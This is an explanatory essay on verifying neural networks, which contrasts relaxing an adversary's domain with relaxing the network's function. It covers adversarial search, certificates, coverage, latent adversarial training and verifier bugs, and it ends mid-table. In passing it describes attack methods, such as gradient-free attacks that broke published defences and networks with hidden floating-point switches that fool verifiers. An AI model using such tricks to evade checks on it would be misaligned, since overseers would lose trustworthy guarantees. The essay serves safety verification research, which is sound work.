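# Relaxing the adversary's domain versus relaxing the network's function

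## Searching for failures and proving there are none

A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which training adjusts to fit data. Running the network on a sample of inputs shows how well it does on average, but that is not enough for some uses. A network that issues turn advisories to aircraft should never advise a turn into a collision, whatever the positions of the two planes, and a hospital that deploys a medical chatbot would like to know that no question will lead it to give dangerous advice.

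Researchers approach such worst-case questions in two ways. Some run an adversary, a procedure that searches for inputs that make the network misbehave. Others try to prove that no such inputs exist. Both tasks are hard, so both groups often replace their task with an easier, "relaxed" one, which can mean two things. Domain relaxation enlarges or replaces the set the adversary may choose from, for example by letting it alter the network's internal activations. "Relaxed adversarial training", a term from the essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, refers to domain relaxation. Function relaxation replaces the network's computation with a looser one that is easier to bound and allows every true output and possibly others.

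Neither relaxation gives a guarantee by itself. A guarantee needs coverage, meaning that every real case lies inside the relaxed set, and a proven upper bound on the worst misbehaviour anywhere in that set.

### The property at stake

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, set out the standard picture of a network as a chain of layers. The input is a vector of numbers, x. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function σ. A common choice of σ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. With z₀ = x,

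zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for i = 1, …, n,

and zₙ is the output. The vectors in between are the network's latent states, also known as activations or hidden states. The layers of a language model are more elaborate, but a language model too computes one vector of activations after another between the text and the prediction.

To state what the network must not do, attach to each input a badness score f(x), which is higher the worse the network behaves on x. Then choose a threshold τ and a set X of inputs that matter, the domain. The property to establish is

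f(x) ≤ τ for every x in X,

or, equivalently, that the maximum of f over X is at most τ.

The standard example is the robustness of an image classifier. Let x₀ be a photograph that the network labels correctly, and let X contain every image whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. Let f(x) be the highest score the network gives to any wrong label minus the score it gives to the right one. With τ = 0, the property is that the network labels every image in X correctly. Many papers define this margin with the opposite sign and minimise it; below, f is always maximised and a high value is always bad. For a chatbot, X might be all prompts up to a certain length, and f(x) the harmfulness rating that a separate classifier gives to the reply, in which case a proof about f would not cover any harm that classifier misses.

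### What a search establishes

X usually holds far too many inputs to try one by one, so an adversary has to be selective. For images the usual tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point in X, computes how f changes with each pixel, and shifts every pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises f. If the result has left X, it moves back to the nearest point inside. Then it repeats:

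xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇f(xₜ) ),

where Π is the move back into X. (The "descent" in the name comes from treating the search as a minimisation of −f.) PGD is a local search. It climbs to a peak of f, and nothing in the procedure shows whether a higher peak stands somewhere else in X.

Adversarial training puts such a search inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

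minimise over θ: the average over training examples (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label and S for the set of permitted perturbations. L is the training loss, which corresponds to f. The adversary solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network and then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the images PGD produced.

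If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted perturbation of that image will fool the network. PGD gives only a lower bound on that maximum, because it returns the loss at one particular input and another permitted input may have a higher loss. To test how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but granted that isolated higher peaks could exist.

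A year later, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues showed how large the gap can get in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). They called the difference between a model's true adversarial risk and the risk that a given adversary measures "obscurity". An obscure defence can score well, for instance by flattening or scrambling the gradients that PGD follows. They therefore attacked published defences with a search that needs no gradients and estimates slopes by comparing f at randomly displaced points. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence for small colour images, fell from 75% under the original evaluation to below 10%. The accuracy of another defence, for larger photographs, fell from 75% to zero. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues barely moved from its 47%, which supports their conjecture only in the sense that one more attack had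 failed to refute it.

Evaluators have since moved from plain PGD to AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as a widely accepted strong test. AutoAttack raises the lower bound but still cannot prove that there are no failures. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains small networks built with known failures that neither PGD nor AutoAttack finds, so taking an empty search as proof would give the wrong answer for every one of those networks.

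Searches by human adversaries also cannot prove that no failures remain. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to filter out story passages in which a character gets hurt. Contractors then wrote injurious passages that the classifier missed, and the team trained it on those passages and repeated the process with other kinds of attack. With a tool that suggested word substitutions, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure at first and 26 minutes after the training. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. Failures became rarer and less blatant, but they did not disappear. An ordinary test set showed neither the improvement nor the remaining problem, since the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages.

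Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses a simple example to illustrate why this tends to go on. Suppose finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. Failure number 16 then takes about 18 hours to find, number 25 a little over a year, and number 35 about 1,100 years. Doubling the testing time uncovers one more failure. If ordinary use of the system then amounts to a thousand times as much searching as the testers did, users will run into about ten failures that testing never reached. Real failures need not follow this curve, and two averages from a filtering experiment do not confirm it. Still, wherever each new failure takes more effort to find than the last, training on the failures found so far leaves some that only deployment will reveal.

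### What a proof needs

A proof has to come from the other side. It needs a number U such that f(x) ≤ U for every x in X, including all the inputs nobody has tried. If x̂ is the worst input a search has found, then

f(x̂) ≤ maximum of f over X ≤ U.

If f(x̂) is above τ, the property is false and x̂ is a counterexample. If U is at most τ, the property is true, and the derivation of U is a certificate, meaning a checkable proof that the property holds for every input in the set. If τ lies between f(x̂) and U, the question is still open, no matter how long the search has run.

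Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, ran both PGD and verifiers on the same handwritten-digit classifiers to bound the share of test images that some permitted perturbation causes a network to misclassify. The images PGD breaks give a lower bound on that share, and the images a verifier fails to certify give an upper bound. They also ran an exact solver with a one-hour time limit. The two networks below have the same small architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and were tested at the same perturbation size, ε = 0.1.

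| How the network was trained | PGD (lower bound) | Exact solver (lower and upper) | Best layer-by-layer relaxation (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially, with PGD | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% |
| To be easy to certify | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% |

For the adversarially trained network, the attack shows that the error is at least about 16%, and the relaxation shows that it is at most 62%. The gap comes partly from failures that PGD missed and partly from looseness in the bound, but we can't tell from these two numbers how much each contributes. The second row shows that the gap depends heavily on how the network was trained.

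Running the network and looking at its answers cannot, in general, produce U. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why for text. If X is every sequence of up to n tokens, its size grows exponentially with n. A sound verifier that treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, make a number of queries proportional to the size of X, because any untested prompt could be the one that fails. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of only 20 tokens, that is about 10⁹⁴ queries.

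Verifiers therefore work from the weights. Even then, the exact problem is NP-hard, so no method solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites this hardness to explain why tools for large networks usually compute approximate bounds. Salman and colleagues mention an early exact solver that could take several hours on a single input to a network of 300 neurons. Verifiers have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest network in the latest annual contest had 138 million parameters, and that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems on the main track. Most of those problems concern image classifiers and controllers, however, and verification of language models is more limited. *Certified Mechanistic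 Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of the attention computation in the first two layers of GPT-2, a model from 2019, but not of the text that GPT-2 produces.

### Sound and complete

A verifier can return "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" for a property that is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. A method that computes a loose but valid U is sound but incomplete, because a U above τ may result from a real failure or only from the looseness of the bound.

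SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, combines search and proof. It first runs PGD and answers "violated" if PGD finds a counterexample. Otherwise it computes an upper bound, then answers "holds" if the bound is good enough and "unknown" if not. It never answers "holds" just because PGD found no counterexample. The competition's scoring encourages this restraint, because a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

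Another entry, SobolBox, does draw conclusions from a search. It samples the domain, improves the most promising points, and answers "holds" if the range of outputs it has seen excludes a violation. Its developer calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox returned 204 of them on the main track, and the organisers marked only two of its answers of any kind as incorrect. However, the organisers catch a false "holds" only when another tool finds a counterexample, so the error count also depends on a search and is a lower bound.

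In software testing, "sound" often has the opposite sense. Lecture notes from the Korean university POSTECH (2025) define a bug-finder as sound if every bug it reports is real, and Godefroid (2005), in *The soundness of bugs is what matters (position statement)*, argued that tools should aim for that. PGD is sound in this sense because anyone can run the network on the input it returns and confirm the failure. Smaragdakis, a programming-languages researcher, traces the confusion to two different claims that a tool's output can represent, "these bugs are real" and "there are no other bugs". A tool can be sound with respect to either. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires both genuine counterexamples and valid proofs. From here on, "sound" refers only to the verdict that a property holds.

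Definitions of "complete" also vary. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a method complete if it confirms every true property. By that definition, a search that answers "holds" whenever it finds no failure is complete, even though its answer does not prove the property. The stricter sense given above applies throughout.

Szász and colleagues also show that a valid proof about a network on paper can fail to hold for the deployed copy. Verifiers analyze a network that computes with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step, and its result depends on the precision and the order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The team built networks with hidden switches triggered by such differences, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the behavior of the deployed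 copies.

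## Identifying what has been relaxed

Mathematical optimisation has a precise definition of relaxation, and it allows for changes to the domain and to the function. Guignard (2003), in *Lagrangean Relaxation*, credits it to work that the operations researcher Arthur Geoffrion published in 1974. Suppose the original problem is to maximise f(x) over all x in X. A second problem, to maximise F(y) over all y in Y, is a relaxation of it if

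1. Y contains X, and
2. F(x) ≥ f(x) for every x in X.

The maximum of F over Y is therefore at least the maximum of f over X. To see why, let x* be the worst input in X. By condition 1, x* is also in Y, and by condition 2, F(x*) is at least f(x*).

Guignard calls the relaxed problem an "optimistic version" of the original because the maximiser can do at least as well in it. Here the adversary is the maximiser, so the relaxed problem gives a pessimistic view of the network's safety.

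Condition 1 is coverage. Domain relaxation replaces X with Y, function relaxation replaces f with F, and a method can do either without the other. *Discrete graphical models* (2020) gives an example of each, shown here with signs flipped for maximisation. Replacing −|x| with −x² on the interval from 0 to 1 changes only the function, making it smooth. Letting x take any value from 0 to 1, when the original problem allowed only 0 and 1, changes only the domain. Guignard's subject, Lagrangean relaxation, changes both. It drops an awkward constraint, which enlarges the domain, and adds a term to the score that is never negative for candidates that obey the constraint.

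When a relaxed test reports a failure, it matters whether the relaxation has changed the score. *Full characterization of core for nonlinear optimization games* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how cooperating players can share a payoff, distinguishes an "extension", in which F equals f everywhere on X, from a relaxation in general, in which F may be higher. If the relaxed maximum under an extension falls on a candidate in X, that candidate is also a worst case of the original problem. Under other relaxations, F may have inflated the candidate's score, and the only way to find out is to run the original network on it.

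### From a looser function to a larger domain

For a layered network, function relaxation can be rewritten as domain relaxation. The way to do it is to treat the activations as variables in their own right. Salman and colleagues start from this formulation, with the signs reversed. Write uᵢ for the vector that enters the nonlinear function at layer i. The exact problem is then to maximise the badness score, computed from the last layer zₙ, over all values of z₀, u₁, z₁, …, uₙ, zₙ that satisfy

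- z₀ is in X,
- uᵢ = Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ for every layer i,
- zᵢ = σᵢ(uᵢ) for every layer i.

The adversary has no more freedom than before, even though it now formally chooses every number inside the network. Once it has chosen the input z₀, the equations determine the rest.

The linear equations are easy to handle. The trouble comes from zᵢ = σᵢ(uᵢ), because the graph of σᵢ is bent. Salman and colleagues replace that equation with a pair of inequalities,

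loᵢ(uᵢ) ≤ zᵢ ≤ hiᵢ(uᵢ),

where loᵢ and hiᵢ are simpler functions that lie below and above σᵢ over the whole range that uᵢ can take. For a ReLU whose input ranges from a negative number l to a positive number k, lo can be the ReLU itself and hi the straight line that joins its values at the two ends, hi(u) = k(u − l)/(k − l).

Replacing the curve σ with a band relaxes the adversary's domain, although it looks like function relaxation. The score is still the same function of zₙ, and only the set of permitted values has grown. This set contains every real case, because the activations the network computes on any x in X satisfy all the inequalities. It also contains combinations of activations that the network would never compute, and the adversary may now choose those.

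Maximizing over the activations for each input recovers the function view. Let F(x) be the highest score the inequalities allow for input x. The domain is again X, and F(x) ≥ f(x) because the inequalities allow the true activations. Both versions have the same maximum because choosing the input and activations together gives the adversary the same highest score as choosing the best activations for each input and then the best input.

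A two-neuron network illustrates this. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, the neurons compute p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(2x − 1), and the badness score is p − q. The true score is zero for x ≤ 0, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5, and falls back to zero at x = 1. After the relaxation, p can take any value from ReLU(x) to (x + 1)/2, while q cannot fall below ReLU(2x − 1). The adversary does best at x = 0.5, where it sets p = 0.75 and q = 0 for a score of 0.75.

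| Input x | True score f(x) | Relaxed score F(x) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the threshold τ is 0.8, the relaxed maximum proves that the network is safe. If τ is 0.6, the network is still safe, but the relaxed adversary reports a failure. The input x = 0.5 is valid, but the report is a false alarm because the network computes p = 0.5 there, not 0.75.

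### Proofs as limits on a stronger adversary

Paul Christiano described the same connection in 2018, starting from proofs instead of networks. Many optimisation problems come in pairs. The "primal" problem is to find the best candidate, and the "dual" problem is to find the best proof that no candidate can beat a certain value. In Christiano's account, the primal problem is the adversary's search for an input on which the system behaves badly, and the dual is an exponentially long list of all inputs, with a check that the system behaves well on each.

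A proof system shortens the list by expanding the set of attacks the adversary may use. The larger set can have a much simpler shape than the original, so a few lines of argument can cover all of it. But because the adversary is now stronger, some true properties can no longer be proved.

The two-neuron network has a proof of this kind. The relaxation allows the adversary only values that satisfy p ≤ (x + 1)/2, q ≥ 0 and q ≥ 2x − 1. Take three quarters of the inequality q ≥ 0 and one quarter of q ≥ 2x − 1, and add them to get q ≥ (2x − 1)/4. Then

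p − q ≤ (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4 = 0.75.

The x cancels, so the bound holds for every input with no need to list them, and the weights are its certificate. Other weights give valid but looser bounds. For example, using only q ≥ 0 gives p − q ≤ (x + 1)/2, which is at most 1. No weights on these inequalities can prove a bound below 0.75, because the relaxed adversary has an attack that achieves exactly 0.75, even though no real input produces it.

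The weights above can be read as the price of each inequality, following Geoffrion (1970), who describes dual values as prices for scarce resources in *Duality in Nonlinear Programming*. Some verification methods are described as putting weights directly on the exact equations zᵢ = σᵢ(uᵢ), with no mention of looser activations. Salman and colleagues proved that, for ReLUs and most other common nonlinear functions, the best bound from such a method equals the bound from the tightest layer-by-layer inequalities. *Discrete graphical models* calls two relaxations equivalent when their bounds coincide. Two papers can therefore describe their methods differently but relax the problem to the same extent.

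Christiano gives three examples of how the choice of proof system determines the adversary's powers.

- **First-order logic.** The proof derives safety from axioms that describe the system. The adversary may offer any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms and contains an attack, whether or not it is the structure the axioms were meant to describe. Christiano notes that this differs from an ordinary attack only in the infinite case.
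- **Sums of squares.** The proof rewrites an expression as a sum of squared polynomials, which cannot be negative. The adversary may offer a "pseudodistribution" over attacks, a table of supposed averages that passes the same limited checks as a real probability distribution but need not come from one.
- **Certain linear-programming proofs.** The adversary looks for an attack on what Christiano calls "a particular extrapolation of the model".

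Christiano does not spell out the last phrase, but the two-neuron network shows what it could mean. The first neuron outputs p = 0.75 on average if x is 1 three quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, so that x averages 0.5. The second neuron outputs q = 0 if x is always 0.5. Each value is possible when the input averages 0.5, but no single distribution of inputs produces both. The adversary is attacking an extrapolated network in which the two can occur together.

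### Relaxing the checker

So far the badness score has been a formula, but nobody can write one for many of the failures that worry AI safety researchers. Christiano considered this lack of a specification a more fundamental obstacle to verification than the amount of computation required. To do without one, he suggested using an external "catastrophe-checker", which judges whether what the system did was catastrophic, and relaxing it so that it can also judge the adversary's expanded set of attacks. The next step would be to train or build an adversary to beat the relaxed checker.

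Under the definition, this changes the function as well as the domain. A checker that judges a prompt and a reply cannot directly judge a vector of activations or a description of a situation, so somebody has to decide how to score these. If a trained model does the scoring, condition 2 no longer holds automatically, because the model may give a real failure a lower score than the original checker would. Testing the model on a sample of real cases cannot rule this out.

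Christiano acknowledged that the dual would then have "a subtle statistical interpretation" and would not be a traditional certificate, but did not work out what the interpretation would be. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives one version of it. The adversary offers pseudo-inputs, which are descriptions of possible inputs, and the essay weighs each by how likely it is to apply in deployment, to estimate the probability that the model will behave unacceptably. For the method to work, the true probability must be below some small number whenever the overseer's estimate is. A well-calibrated estimate would be valuable, but it would not establish that f(x) ≤ τ for every x in X.

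### Sets that leave out real cases

Every layer-by-layer function relaxation enlarges the domain of latent states, but the converse is false. A researcher can let the adversary choose from any set of latent states, and that set may not contain all the real ones. If it does not, it is not a relaxation in the mathematical sense, even if the paper calls it one.

A common choice of domain is a small region around the activations that the network computes for some example. Take the two-neuron network at x = 0, where p and q are both zero, and let the adversary change each by up to 0.1. The highest score it can reach is 0.2, at p = 0.1 and q = −0.1. No input produces that state, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The real state at x = 0.5, with p = 0.5 and q = 0, scores 0.5 but lies outside the region. If τ is 0.3, even a perfect search of this region finds no failure, although the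 network fails on every input between 0.3 and 0.7.

Widening the region to 1 in each direction would include all the real states, but it would also let the adversary reach a score of 2, four times the true maximum. The inequalities give a much tighter maximum of 0.75 because they constrain each activation in terms of the input. Christiano noted both sides of this problem when he suggested that an adversary might control some of a model's internal computation. The adversary should be able to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but with too much power it could cause a failure in any model.

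### Questions to put to a paper

**Which variables does the adversary control?** They may be pixels, words, a description of a situation, or the activations at one layer or every layer. In ordinary adversarial training on images, the adversary controls only the pixels and the network computes the rest, so nothing has been relaxed. If the adversary misses a failure among the permitted images, the problem is the search, not the domain.

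To identify what a method has relaxed, we can check which of the equations tying its free variables to a real input it dropped or loosened. Layer-by-layer verification keeps all the linear equations and loosens the nonlinear ones. An adversary that sets the activations at layer 10 directly drops every equation up to that layer and keeps all the later ones. If the method also replaces the score, as with a relaxed catastrophe-checker, it also matters whether the new score can ever be lower than the old one on a real case.

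**Is the new set proved to contain the old one?** For the inequalities above, the proof is that the activations from any real run satisfy them. This relies on the ranges l and k being correct for every neuron, and it is easy to overlook where a paper got them. Salman and colleagues compute the ranges layer by layer, solving the same kind of relaxed problem for each neuron. Suppose someone instead estimated them for the two-neuron network from a sample of runs that included no x above 0.3. The upper line for p would then be too low and would rule out the larger inputs. The calculation would return 0.3 as an upper bound on a score that actually reaches 0.5.

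## Deciding whether a relaxed result is a guarantee

A relaxed test produces a number U, which the tester compares with the threshold τ. The real network can be written as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns an input x into a latent state and g turns the latent state into a badness score. The tester chooses a set Z of latent states for the adversary to pick from, and may also replace g with a function ĝ that is easier to bound. The property holds for the real network on every x in X if U ≤ τ and three conditions are met.

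1. **Coverage:** Z contains h(x) for every x in X.
2. **No understatement:** ĝ(z) ≥ g(z) for every latent state z that some x in X produces.
3. **Upper bound:** U ≥ ĝ(z) for every z in Z.

For the proof, take any x in X and let z = h(x). Coverage puts z in Z, so the other two conditions apply to it:

f(x) = g(z) ≤ ĝ(z) ≤ U ≤ τ.

Coverage and no understatement restate the definition of a relaxation for latent states. If a test works directly on inputs, h returns x, and if it relaxes only the domain, ĝ is g. A test that breaks either condition may still give the right answer, but it gives no reason to trust it.

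### Three tests that miss the same failure

Consider a small network with the badness score

s(x) = 10 · ReLU( ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.9 ), for x from −1 to 1.

Its latent state is the pair (a, b), where a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and g(a, b) = 10 · ReLU(a + b − 0.9). One of the neurons is always zero, so a + b equals |x|. The score is zero until |x| reaches 0.9 and then rises to its maximum of 1 at x = 1 and x = −1.

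Suppose someone claims that s(x) ≤ 0.5. The claim is false whenever |x| > 0.95, but each of the next three tests returns 0.

One tester runs a gradient search over the inputs, starting from x = 0. The outer ReLU receives −0.9 there, so a small change in x does not change the score. The gradient is therefore zero, and the search never moves. This test relaxes nothing, so coverage and no understatement both hold, but 0 is only the score at one input, not an upper bound. Random restarts would help here, because each has a one in ten chance of landing on a slope, and fifty would all miss only about 0.5% of the time. Other failures are much harder to find. In *SoundnessBench*, 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each did not find the planted failures. In two of its networks, the average distance from a planted failure to a correctly classified input was less than 0.001.

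Another tester lets the adversary choose any latent state within 0.4 of (0, 0) in each coordinate, and calculates the maximum exactly. In this box a + b is at most 0.8, so the score is always 0 and U = 0 is a valid upper bound over the box. But the box leaves out (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the network fails worst. Coverage therefore fails, and the tester has proved only that s(x) = 0 when |x| ≤ 0.4.

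A third tester uses the full square, with a and b each anywhere from 0 to 1. Every real latent state lies inside it, so coverage holds. The tester then runs a gradient search from (0, 0), where the outer ReLU is again switched off, and gets 0. This time the upper-bound condition fails. The larger domain makes searching easier, because the score has a nonzero slope on about 60% of the square but on only 10% of the inputs. A random start would therefore probably lead to (1, 1), but no input produces that state, so the tester would still need to look for a real failure.

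An interval bound over the same square needs no search. Since a and b are each at most 1, a + b − 0.9 is at most 1.1, which gives U = 11. All three conditions hold. Because 11 is above 0.5, the test returns "unknown" and does not certify the false claim.

### Coverage from proofs and from data

In the example, proving coverage is easy because ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 for every permitted x. For a network that reads camera images, a set that provably covers every case may be too loose to be useful. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, with a network from the carmaker Audi that proposes a car's next waypoint. They wanted to prove, for instance, that it never suggests steering far left when the road bends right.

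They analysed only the layers close to the output. Bounds calculated through all the earlier layers would have covered every possible image, including textureless ones that no car would encounter. So they recorded the neurons' values on training images from a stretch of German motorway and used the recorded ranges as Z. New images can produce values outside these ranges, so the proof holds only while the neurons stay within them. A monitor has to check the neurons while the car is driving and warn if a value leaves its range.

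Adding a monitor would also make the small box in the example usable. If the monitor warns whenever a or b exceeds 0.4, the tester can correctly say that s(x) ≤ 0.5 unless there is a warning, as there would be at x = 1. How useful this is depends on what happens after the warning. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) note in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that a car keeps moving between a perception error and its detection, and if the delay is too long, even full braking will not prevent a collision.

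With the monitored ranges, Cheng, Huang and colleagues could prove that the Audi network never steers far left on a right-hand bend, but not that it never suggests going straight on such a bend. They found that separate ranges for each neuron often allowed too many combinations, and in some cases they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons.

Their proof has another gap because it covers only the latent states that a trained classifier accepts as showing a right-hand bend. The team used a classifier because nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a formula over pixels. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the classifier misses it, the claim holds only with probability 1 − γ.

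A text benchmark in the 2026 verification competition also relies on data for coverage. Ladner and colleagues describe how its designers took sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, and generated variants by changing characters and words or by paraphrasing. The designers converted each variant into a vector of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box around all the variants of a sentence. A verifier can prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The proof covers the generated variants, but a user's own wording may fall outside the box, and only measurement can show how often it does.

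Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a network against an adversary that perturbs its latent states. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tests a version in which the adversary may move a training example's latent state a limited distance. The method then clips the result to the range of activations in the current batch. If the batch in our example contained only x = −0.3 and x = 0.2, clipping would keep both a and b at or below 0.3, and the adversary could not reach the failure. The adversary also searches with PGD, so the method gives no upper bound either. Casper and colleagues aim to train against failures that are hard to trigger from the input, and they do not present the method as a proof. They argue that LAT has this potential because the adversary can access latent states that no real input produces.

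### Scores that are too low

Suppose a tester uses the full square but cannot evaluate g on latent states directly, so they train a model ĝ to imitate it. All the training runs have |x| ≤ 0.9, where the score is 0, and ĝ learns to return 0 everywhere. ĝ matches g on every training run, and its exact maximum over the square is 0. Coverage and the upper bound both hold, yet the false claim s(x) ≤ 0.5 passes because ĝ understates the score where the network fails. A trained catastrophe-checker like the one Christiano suggested could fail in the same way.

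A hand-written rule for constructing ĝ also has assumptions that a tester needs to check. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) speeds up verification by shrinking a network in ways that can only raise its output. One step merges two neurons that both push the output up, taking the larger of their incoming weights and adding their outgoing weights. This works if the incoming values cannot be negative, as with pixel intensities or the outputs of an earlier ReLU layer. But our x can be negative. Merging a and b would give 10 · ReLU(2 · ReLU(x) − 0.9), which is 0 at x = −1, where the true score is 1.

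A programming error has also introduced understatement into two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which calculate bounds with the same software library. Some image networks contain average-pooling layers, which slide a window across the image and average the values inside it. The library calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When a network used a different step, the library gave no warning and bounded the wrong network. *SoundnessBench* exposed the mistake when versions of both tools certified all nine properties that planted failures had made false on one pooling network. The library's developers have since fixed it.

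Rounding can cause similar errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found counterexamples to a complete verifier's robustness claims, and constructed networks on which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. Rounding inside a verifier can make U too small, but the verifier can prevent this by always rounding its bounds outwards. It is harder to prevent rounding inside the deployed network from pushing the real score above ĝ.

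The order of operations can even vary at random between runs, and Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound for such deployments. Fixed-point arithmetic may avoid this problem because engineers can bound its rounding error.

### Estimates that are not bounds

A tester can also get an upper bound from the slope of the score. In the example, the slope always stays between −10 and 10, and s(0) = 0, so s(x) ≤ 10 for every x from −1 to 1. This bound is loose but valid. A tester who doesn't know the maximum slope might measure the slope at ten random inputs and use the largest value. But all ten inputs have about a one in three chance of falling in the flat middle, which would give a supposed bound of 0.

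CLEVER, a robustness score for classifiers, uses sampled gradients to estimate how large a perturbation must be to fool a network. Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that it can overestimate this size when a network's gradients are misleading, so the score does not guarantee that smaller perturbations will fail.

For the same reason, correlations between attacks do not give a bound. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) compares prompt attacks on language models with tampering attacks, which alter the model's weights or latent activations. The success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of held-out prompt attacks, which can help an evaluator predict how well a model will withstand new prompt attacks. But the model may still fail on some prompt even if a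 search over latent activations finds no successful attack.

Anyone relying on a U from a formal verifier has to trust the code that calculated it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT in the 2026 competition and one from α,β-CROWN. One of the benchmarks encodes 100 logic problems with known answers as networks, so a wrong verdict can be detected even when no other tool disagrees. In the longer term, the organisers would like every "holds" verdict to come with a proof that can be checked separately.

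### What to do with a reported failure

The claim that s(x) ≤ 2 is true, but the interval bound is still 11, which is too loose to prove it. The worst state in the square is (1, 1), which no input can produce because a = 1 requires x = 1 and b = 1 requires x = −1. The two neurons are never positive together, so the reported failure is a false alarm.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) calls the cause the "dependency problem". Interval arithmetic treats a and b as if they varied separately, although both depend on x. One remedy is to split the input range at 0. For x from 0 to 1, b is zero and the bound is 10 · (1 − 0.9) = 1. By symmetry, the bound for x from −1 to 0 is also 1. Together these bounds prove that s(x) ≤ 1, which settles the claim. A triangle-shaped relaxation that ties each neuron to x also settles it.

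The tester could also remove from Z every state in which both neurons are positive. Z would still cover every input, because no input produces such a state, and the maximum over the remaining states is 1. In larger networks it is harder to prove which combinations can occur. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe monitors that store the on-off patterns of neurons seen in a dataset. A tester who used such a list to shrink Z would again need a monitor to catch inputs with new patterns.

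Ruling out one false alarm does not show that the network is safe. The state (1, 1) is also impossible when the claim is s(x) ≤ 0.5, but that claim is false.

A failure found through function relaxation is easier to check, because it comes with an input. In another of their steps, Liu, Xing and colleagues replace a neuron that pushes the output up with a constant, the highest value it can take. Replacing b with 1 in the example gives

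F(x) = 10 · ReLU( ReLU(x) + 0.1 ),

which never understates s. At x = 1 it equals 11, an apparent counterexample to s(x) ≤ 2. Running the original network at x = 1 gives a score of 1, so this is a false alarm. The procedure then restores some of the detail it removed, in this case b, and verifies again. It repeats this until it has either a proof or a counterexample that the original network confirms. With this method, two exact verifiers needed up to 86.3% and 78.0% less time.

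The relaxed function F can also help a search for counterexamples. Starting from x = 0.1, a gradient search on s does not move because s is flat there. A search on F climbs to x = 1, where the true score s(1) = 1 refutes the claim that s(x) ≤ 0.5. From x = −0.1, F is also flat, so a search on F would not move either.

Even checking a counterexample on the original network can relax the problem by accident. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance. In our example, an input tolerance of 0.01 would admit x = 1.01, where the score is 1.1, as a counterexample to the true claim that s(x) ≤ 1. The scoring could therefore accept both a proof of a property and a counterexample to it. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required inputs to satisfy the constraints exactly. A tool still gets its points for a counterexample whose output misses the output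 constraints by no more than 0.0001, but that counterexample does not count against a tool that returned "holds".

To check a latent failure by running the network, the tester needs an input that produces the latent state. The test may not supply one, because an adversary that picks a latent state directly does not have to find such an input or show that one exists.

| Type of test | If it reports no failure | If it reports a failure |
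|---|---|---|
| Domain relaxation with local search | This proves nothing. The search may have missed a failure inside Z, and there may be others outside it. | The failure is real only if a permitted input produces that latent state. Look for such an input and run the network on it. |
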